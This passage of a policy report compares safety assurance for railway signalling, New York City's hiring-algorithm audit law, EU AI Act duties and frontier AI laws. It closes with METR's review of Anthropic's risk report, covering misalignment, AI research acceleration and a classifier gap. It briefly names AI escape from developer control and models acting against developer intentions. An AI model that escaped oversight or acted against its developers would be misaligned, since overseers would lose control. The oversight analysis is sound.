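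Hong Kong's rail regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), investigated the collision with three outside experts or firms. EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) traces it to a programming error from July 2017. The supplier, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, normally used two control computers, with the second ready to take over, but had added a third for this line. To prevent a data fault from disabling all three, the third computer did not copy some data from the others and had to rebuild it when it took over.

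That data included the list of places where two trains could meet, such as the Central crossover. Because of the error, the software never ran the routine that rebuilt the list. When the drill simulated a failure of the first two computers, the third took control without any record that trains could meet at the crossover and allowed both trains to enter it.

The paperwork for the 2017 change mentioned other data that the third computer would not copy, but not this list, so the people who later verified the software had no written requirement to check it against. The supplier's risk assessment did not fully cover the third computer, and nobody had simulated trains on conflicting routes while it was taking over. After the accident, EMSD simulated that scenario with the same software, and the two simulated trains also collided.

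The contract required compliance with EN 50128 and EN 50129. EMSD concluded that the development had not met EN 50128, and its outside consultants also found breaches of EN 50129. A paper from Hong Kong's District Councils (2019) had described the project and its tests as strictly following international standards.

In October 2018, five months before the collision, the independent safety assessor reported weaknesses in the supplier's safety assurance that could lead to an unsafe event. In February 2019, and again on 5 March, it told MTR that it did not believe the system fully complied with international standards. Engineers had kept finding latent safety problems in the core software even after it received a safety certificate, and the assessor considered the likelihood of an unsafe event unacceptably high.

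MTR responded by postponing the system's opening by six months, to the end of 2019, but continued the drills. The collision happened in the ninth drill, with 34 trains on the line. The assessor's contract covered whether the system was ready for passengers but not whether it was ready for tests with trains. MTR had not told EMSD about the assessor's latest findings. According to one of EMSD's consultants, people on the project had also mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drill.

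EMSD's experts disagreed about how clear the warning had been. The railway consultancy TPD System Asia treated the unresolved objections as a contributing factor. Roderick Smith, a professor at Imperial College London, pointed out that nobody had told MTR plainly that further testing was an unacceptable risk or should stop until new software arrived. The assessor had not found the error either. The extra checks it had prompted were mostly complete by 1 March and also missed the error. EMSD's consultants thought an overdue software audit might have missed it too.

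The process audit in this case gave a correct warning but did not locate the fault, much as FDA inspections predicted recalls without showing which device would fail. The warning did not prevent the collision, because the assessor reported to a client that was already behind schedule. In Gujarat, by contrast, the audits went to a regulator that could penalise the plants.

Denise Tsang reported in the South China Morning Post that MTR's own investigators blamed the supplier, Thales, for three errors in carrying out the 2017 change. EMSD agreed about the programming error but also advised MTR to avoid relying too much on its contractor. Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021) records that MTR had specified the third computer in the contract to make the service more reliable. That computer also introduced a new way for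 trains to collide. In Wales, as in Hong Kong, the failure came while the system was recovering from a disruption, a condition that ordinary running seldom tests.

MTR agreed to extend the assessor's job to cover the safety of tests with trains, and to simulate more situations beforehand. On another line with a different signalling system, an assessor confirmed that the system was fit for tests with moving trains before MTR resumed them, according to Railway Technology. The Tsuen Wan line was to open with only the first two computers. The expected completion date moved from 2018 to about 2023, and then to 2025 at the earliest, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022). Moving tests restarted only in June 2024, with a single train on part of the line, according to MTR Corporation's *New Signalling System for MTR Tsuen Wan Line Begins On-site Train Test*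 (2024).

### American rules: a target in law, proof on paper

US regulations set a safety target for computer-based signalling. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Positive Train Control (PTC) Analyses* describes the rules that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) adopted in 2005 as minimum, performance-based standards. The rules require a railroad to show with a high degree of confidence that a new product will not make the railway riskier than it was, rather than to meet a fixed failure rate such as one in a billion hours.

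The baseline for the comparison is the *previous condition*, which a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile defines as the estimated risk in the relevant part of the existing operation. The railroad sets out its evidence in a Product Safety Plan, which covers how it will develop, install and maintain the product. In the short form of the risk assessment, analysts list the hazardous events, calculate the mean time between them for the old and new arrangements, and compare the results, according to the criteria on CustomsMobile. A parallel rule for locomotive electronics requires an upper bound on each risk estimate, which analysts find by varying their assumptions.

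Suppose dispatchers on a single-track line give orders by radio, and two trains receive authority for the same track once in 100,000 hours. A railroad proposes a computer system and calculates from the failure rates of its parts that it would make this error once in ten million hours, so it passes the comparison with the dispatchers by a factor of 100. But if the system also had a design fault that surfaced after 58,000 hours, as the one on the Cambrian lines did, it would be more dangerous than the dispatchers, and analysts could not tell this from the failure rates of the parts. Under the rules, analysts are supposed to consider software, but they have to either assume a failure rate for it or argue that the development process kept mistakes out.

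Comparing a new system with the one it replaced still has an advantage over using a safety integrity level (SIL), because the old system has an accident record and part of the calculation can rest on outcome evidence. If the old risk was high, a few years of use could show whether the new system had reduced it. But a target based on the old risk does less to encourage improvement on a line that was already poorly protected.

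Congress went further after a commuter train and a freight train collided in Los Angeles in September 2008, killing 25 people. It required many main lines to have *positive train control*, which stops or slows a train automatically if the driver does not. FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2009) proposed performance standards and the documents a railroad would have to submit for approval. The final rules, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Requirements for Positive Train Control systems* (2012), require each system to "reliably and functionally prevent" train-to-train collisions. They also allow alternative arrangements at some crossings between rail lines if an FRA-approved safety plan shows that these are equally safe.

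A railroad files an implementation plan, a development plan and a safety plan. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) can give a type of system an approval number if it agrees that the system could meet the requirements. The rules require a result, but a railroad demonstrates it before use with analysis, tests and documents. American rules therefore rely on much the same kinds of evidence as European ones.

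FRA has since added some outcome evidence. Under a 2021 rule change, railroads regularly report how often positive train control fails to start, cuts out or malfunctions, and how much traffic it covered. These events are common enough to count, unlike the collisions the system is meant to prevent. They are similar to the Cambrian restarts, which were evidence that the system was performing below expectations long before it put anyone in danger.

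### Rail's record and the approvals nobody investigates

Railways have a very good safety record despite the Welsh and Hong Kong failures. On Britain's main-line railway, no passenger died in a train crash between February 2007 and August 2020, when people made more than a billion journeys a year. Badly maintained points caused the 2007 crash, and a landslip onto the track caused the 2020 one. Software faults have caused few of the world's fatal train accidents.

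In July 2011 a high-speed train ran into a stationary one near Wenzhou in China, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged the signalling equipment, which kept treating the track as empty because that had been its last reading before the damage. Government investigators blamed serious design flaws and lax approval. The screen on the Cambrian line had the same basic weakness, since it kept displaying old data as if it were current.

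The Cambrian line also had a fatal collision in October 2024, when a train failed to stop in a passing loop at Talerddig and hit another. One passenger died. Early findings pointed to wheels sliding on slippery rails and to blocked hoses that should have spread sand for grip. The movement authority system sets where a train must stop, but it cannot improve the grip between the wheels and the rails.

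It is hard to say whether software standards contributed much to the good record or added little to careful design. Most trains in Britain still run under older signalling, whose designs engineers have refined over more than a century. Railways have a safe state that aircraft lack, because a malfunctioning signalling computer can usually stop every train. Better track, sturdier carriages and automatic brakes have also saved lives.

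Accident reports alone would make the approval process look worse than it is. RAIB examined the approval of GEST because GEST failed, and it found a borrowed safety argument, an empty test and an objection that the assessor closed too early. Many other approvals may contain similar lapses that nobody has examined because no failure followed. There is also no accident to investigate when the process works as intended and an assessor stops a dangerous design before it reaches the track. Accident reports therefore deal almost entirely with failed approvals, and cannot show what share of all approvals fail.

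Singapore's transport minister said in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that 86 metros in 40 countries used adapted versions of Thales's system. If each had run for ten years without a dangerous failure, they would have accumulated about 7.5 million hours, enough to support SIL 2 but not SIL 3. Even this figure would overstate the evidence, because each metro has its own version, and the Hong Kong error was in a part that the supplier had added for Hong Kong.

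Accident reports also miss faults that do no visible harm. Three drivers passed the Welsh crossings without reporting the missing restrictions. If the fourth had done the same, staff might have noticed only when somebody next tried to change a restriction.

A better test of the standards would start with a random sample of approved signalling systems instead of with accidents. Assessors who did not know the systems' service records could score each safety case, checking in particular whether tests supported its main claims. Researchers could then compare the scores with restarts, wrong displays and other failures per hour of use. Collisions would be too rare for this comparison, but ten systems restarting at the Cambrian rate would have more than 500 restarts in five years.

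## New York City's audit law for hiring software

The assessors who reviewed signalling in Wales and Hong Kong reported to their clients, and the public learned what they had written only after something went wrong. New York City, by contrast, makes employers publish audits of the software they use to choose staff. The law addresses discrimination rather than injury, and it is much narrower than the documentation duties in the EU's AI Act. But the city has enforced it since July 2023, and researchers and a state auditor have examined how it works in practice.

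### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a candidate for a job or promotion. To be covered, the software must "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. This could include a program that ranks CVs, but normally not a spreadsheet.

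The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its rules cover software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions (DCWP, 2023). The law therefore applies to a firm that gives a program's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, but a firm that uses the same program with the weights reversed does not need an audit.

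An employer or employment agency that uses such a tool must make sure an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The tool's vendor has no such duty, although it can commission an audit for its customers to use. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, rules out auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But DCWP does not approve auditors, and the companies choose their own, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

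The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must give the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also state how many applicants the auditor could not place in a category. Applicants who live in the city must receive notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool on them.

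The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit might help someone bring one, so an employer may think it safer to publish nothing.

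### The impact ratio

Auditors first calculate each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward. They then divide that rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the women's impact ratio is

0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67

The men's ratio is 1. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the overall median.

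US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, so a ratio of 0.67 would usually prompt a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. The employer could publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. Local Law 144 is therefore a process rule, even though the document it requires contains measured results, unlike a signed design review.

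The ratio is only a rough sign of discrimination. A gap may reflect real differences in applicants' qualifications, and a tool with equal selection rates may still reject the wrong people. A gap can also be due to chance when there are few applicants. For example, selecting three of ten men and two of ten women gives the same 0.67. DCWP has not set a test for statistical significance.

DCWP also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. In this invented example, a large employer's even results hide a smaller one's very uneven results:

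| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.33 |
| Combined | 330 of 1,100 | 310 of 1,100 | 0.94 |

Employer B could post the 0.94. Scores can mislead in a similar way, because employers seldom use the median as the cutoff. Men and women may be equally likely to score above it while men take most of the top 20 places, and the employer may interview only those 20 applicants.

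### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public collection of the audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for those published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to manage applications.

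Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In an earlier sample of 13 reports, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because a typical report contains many ratios, about 30 in the earlier sample, so it can easily include a low one even if low ratios are rare.

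Some of the figures had little to do with the tool. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants, and DCWP requires only that they explain its source. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which would favour no group whatever the real tool did. That audit gave no evidence about the tool's bias, just as the test on the Cambrian line could not show whether the screen was correct.

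Missing information is a more common problem. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors may not guess it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could change the results. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants gave no answer. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between

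*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selected 150 of 500 white applicants (30%) and 135 of 500 Black applicants (27%), a ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not state their race. If all 200 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 135/700, or 19%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.60.

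By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that its assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, the share would fall to 28%.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also largely leave it to the auditor, or to whoever sets standards for auditors, to decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors differed even in how they calculated impact ratios. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor compares each group with the most selected one. One auditor reported whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed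 one. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, June 2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In the study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

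The figures cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law, because an outsider cannot tell why an audit is missing. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, which would be a breach. Notices may be missing from a website because employers can legally send them by email or post.

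Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to tell anyone. A process audit normally starts from a list of those who must do the paperwork. The FDA knows which plants make medical devices, and Gujarat's regulator knew which factories had to be audited, but DCWP has no list of the employers its law covers.

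The same discretion affects the published results. If employers with poor ratios are more likely to stop using a tool, reclassify it or publish nothing, the published ratios will look better than those of the tools in use. The published crash rates for driverless cars have a similar weakness.

### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective".

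DCWP examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff then examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

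The 17 were potential violations that nobody had ruled on. Even so, the two public bodies reached very different counts from the same documents. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison does not cover employers that should have published but did not.

DCWP relied mostly on complaints to find those employers. But when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants who received no notice may also not know that software assessed them, which makes them less likely to complain. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely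 used it.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, check audits more carefully, monitor whether employers renew them each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Without that work, a low number of complaints is weak support for its view that most employers comply.

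### What changed in 2026

The city has given DCWP more capacity, but the audit appears unchanged. As of August 2026, DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still referred employers to the 2023 rule.

The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. More staff could check more audits, but they would still have to establish which employers the law covers.

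A separate measure, Local Law 25 of 2026, orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees. The New York City Council asked for the study to cover hiring, so it may produce evidence about one large employer, the city itself.

### Whether hiring became fairer

The law was meant to reduce discrimination, but the evidence so far mostly concerns paperwork. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or only making it harder to monitor. The law could increase discrimination if employers drop their tools to avoid the audit and leave decisions to managers, who may be more biased. The law does not require anyone to publish managers' selection rates.

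The published audits cannot settle the question, because none predate the law and they leave out employers that published nothing. They are also hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address. Few audits gave the tool's version number, so a better ratio could mean that the vendor improved the tool or that the auditor used different data.

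A stronger study would send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, before and after audits become compulsory, and compare the change in employers' responses with the change in a city without such a law. It is too late to collect the earlier data in New York, but another city could collect them before its own law took effect. The comparison might still understate the law's effect, since a vendor that corrected its tool for New York would probably sell the same version elsewhere.

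Defenders of the law see it as a first step towards disclosure. The research institute Data & Society wrote its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* while the agency was drafting its rules, and noted that the law was among the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the agency that the law was a "landmark framework" but asked it to define an adequate audit. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* cited the law as an example of a city acting without a broad national law.

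Disclosure has had some value. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random scores and the missing data only because employers had to publish their audits. Outsiders can't examine ISO 26262 safety assessments in the same way because carmakers keep them private. Although Wright and colleagues criticize the law, they call it promising and credit it with creating a market for auditors and making some information public.

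The law also depends on job seekers using that information, for instance by avoiding employers whose tools have poor ratios. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study with Cornell University and Data & Society that found job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Applicants who do find them may have little choice, because employers must let them request another selection process but generally do not have to provide one.

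Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to make employers submit every audit to the regulator in a standard format, for a public archive that keeps old versions. This would make the audits much easier to find and compare. To deal with null compliance, a law would also have to make employers declare which hiring tools they use, including those they believe are exempt.

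## Documentation duties in the EU AI Act and frontier AI laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many kinds of software and requires a whole file of documentation, whereas New York's audit law requires one short document about one kind of software. The Act's most demanding rules apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use to make decisions about people, AI in critical infrastructure, and AI built into some products that already need approval, such as medical devices. The Act largely leaves cars, trains and aircraft to their own approval laws.

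### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications. Under the Act, the company is the *provider* and has most of the duties. It must run a risk management system, which Article 9 calls a "continuous iterative process" over the program's whole life. It must list the foreseeable risks, such as ranking women lower than equally qualified men, reduce them, and test the program against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand. Its training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

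The provider must describe the design, data, tests and risk controls in a technical file and keep the file for ten years. The program must log events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The design must let a person understand the program's limits, override a ranking and stop the program. The provider also needs a quality management system.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which providers of hiring software do themselves by checking their quality system and technical file against the Act. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. After the sale it must collect data on how the program performs and report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental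 rights, so unlawful discrimination by the program could count.

| Duty | Process or outcome | Nearest counterpart in devices, cars or rail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Process | Hazard analysis for cars, hazard log on railways |
| Data governance | Process, with some requirements on the data itself | No close counterpart |
| Technical documentation | Process | Premarket file for a device |
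| Logs | Process, but supplies outcome evidence | Event recorders in cars |
| Human oversight | Process | Signallers' check of the screen on the Cambrian line |
| Accuracy and robustness | Closest to an outcome rule, but with no fixed level | Tolerable hazard rates on railways |
| Quality management system | Process | FDA's Part 820 |
| Conformity assessment | Process | Independent safety assessment on railways |
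| Post-market monitoring | Process, but collects outcome evidence | Monitoring under the UN rules for driverless cars |
| Incident reports | Process, but supplies outcome evidence | Device reports to the FDA, crash reports to NHTSA |

None of these duties is an outcome rule, because none sets a limit on harm. The accuracy duty comes closest, since it requires the provider to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but the Act does not specify a figure. Two companies could sell hiring programs with very different error rates and both comply.

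A weakness of the human oversight duty is that people can correct only the errors they can see. Signallers in Wales had the same problem when they checked a screen that had frozen. A recruiter who reads the top 20 applications will not notice that the program wrongly ranked a good candidate 300th.

### Safeguards that the Act lacks or limits

For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, no outsider has to read the file before the product goes on sale. The main exception is biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Their providers need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied approved standards. Providers can normally choose any notified body, and they pay for its work, as factories did under Gujarat's old audit system. AI in medical devices goes through the assessment that device law already requires, which often involves a notified body.

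Once a product is on sale, national authorities can demand its technical file and training data, and in some cases its source code, which is more power than New York's regulator has used. Under the 2024 text, a provider that thinks its listed system is not high-risk must write down why and register the system. This addresses the problem of employers silently deciding that the law doesn't cover them, because authorities at least have a list to check.

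Another gap is the Act's incident record for high-risk systems, which will start almost empty. The FDA could see a pattern in infusion pumps because it had years of reports to compare, and NHTSA has collected complaints about cars for decades. Many of the people affected by high-risk systems will see no reason to complain, since a rejected applicant seldom learns how the program ranked anyone else.

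Engineers in the older industries also agree on what counts as a failure. A pump that gives ten times the prescribed dose has failed, and so has a signal that shows green with a train ahead. Whether a hiring program should have ranked an applicant tenth or fortieth is often a matter of opinion. Even where a failure is clear, the Act does not require providers to report how much a system was used along with its incidents. Suppose one hiring program has ten incidents after ranking ten million applicants, and another has two after ranking 100,000. The second has fewer incidents but 20 times the incident rate.

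The Act also has no integrity levels within its high-risk category. Providers of software that marks exams have the same list of duties as providers of software that helps run a power grid, although they must take the software's purpose into account when applying them. A signalling engineer can look up which techniques a SIL 4 system calls for, but an AI provider has to decide how much testing is enough and, for most uses, assess its own compliance.

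### Standards, delays and costs

Standards are supposed to specify what words such as "appropriate" require. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers.

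The first reference to a harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, came in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. Providers have an approved way to organise their paperwork before they have one for measuring accuracy or robustness. This order is understandable, because quality systems are similar across industries and a committee can borrow from existing standards. Fenton and Neil's objection to software standards applies here too, since nobody has shown that following the standard will reduce harm.

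Outsiders have had trouble following the drafting of EU standards for AI. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Secrecy matters more here than in most technical committees because the standards will determine much of what the law requires in practice.

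The late standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The amending law, often called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to begin. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

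Besides moving dates, the amendment lightened requirements for some categories of business (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a wider enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore sell the same hiring program for years after 2027 without compiling the file.

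Estimates of compliance costs differ mainly because they count different firms and systems. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. In the study behind the proposal, the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone estimated that a firm with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

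The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the Commission's material to estimate a total cost of €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that their figures applied only to high-risk systems, and in full only to firms that had none of the required practices in place. That reply is persuasive about the total, but less so about a small company entering the market, which may well have no quality system. All the estimates date from before the final text and the standards. They also cover only costs, because nobody estimated the harm that the duties would prevent.

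### Rules for the most capable models

A high-risk system has a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini can write code, answer medical questions or help plan a crime. The EU, California and New York have written separate rules for the most capable of these models, called *frontier* models. The rules mainly aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

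The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign this chapter write a safety framework that states how they will identify risks, what levels of risk they will accept and what they will do when a model approaches those levels. They then report how they applied the framework to each model.

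California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for firms with revenue over $500 million | Similar to California |
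| Main documents | Framework and model reports sent to the AI Office, with summaries published where necessary | Published framework and a public report on each new model | Published framework |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Usually required, with exceptions | Not required, but the firm must describe any it uses | Not required |
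| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These are process rules with some reporting of outcomes. The company chooses its own limits, much as Toyota chose its own coding rules. Under SB 53, though, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty. This makes the promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate" than a promise of 200 hours of testing by outside experts.

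The code is more detailed about organisation. Its Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and giving assurance about it. It also requires a healthy risk culture and adequate staff, money and computing power for the people who hold these responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these measures using practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities.

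An auditor could complete most of such a checklist in a day, and knowing who had the authority to stop a release would be useful. Culture is much harder to check. The FDA tried to appraise it in the Pre-Cert pilot and ended up with summaries too vague to support decisions.

Regulators have started to ask about events as well as documents. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). From 2027, California must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives. These summaries could become the first official record of how often frontier models go wrong, although the state defines a reportable incident narrowly and the companies decide whether an event meets the definition.

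### Checking Anthropic's risk report against its internal data

The accuracy of published reports depends on who can check them. The best public test so far concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes risk reports under its own safety policy. Its second report, published in August 2026, has 186 pages and assesses the models the company had on 15 July.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the security content of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter against dangerous use, and revised one of its past risk ratings as a result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but had not expected the company to volunteer so many. The disclosures are some evidence that a duty to document can expose faults, although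 the company might have found this gap without writing a report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different levels of access. One concerned *misalignment*, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the document, so they could find gaps in its argument but had to take its facts on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

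The other section covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build their successors may move faster than its safety checks, and Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR had much more evidence for this section. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers.

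According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public report that AI had sped up progress substantially, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, two years of earlier progress would take about 12.2 months, less than a week longer than at a factor of two.

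The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate but sounded firmer than the private text supported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR disagreed about the threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. An auditor who checked only that the report existed, covered the required subjects and carried the right signatures would have passed it, and an expert who read only the public version could not have seen how close the estimate was to the threshold.

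METR's own estimate is uncertain. In a companion study, most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9. An October estimate also cannot establish where the July models stood. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study and thought the threshold had been crossed.

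Anthropic could also decline METR's requests for data, and it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a plausible safety argument as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR disclosed where they affected its findings, so readers can see how much is missing.

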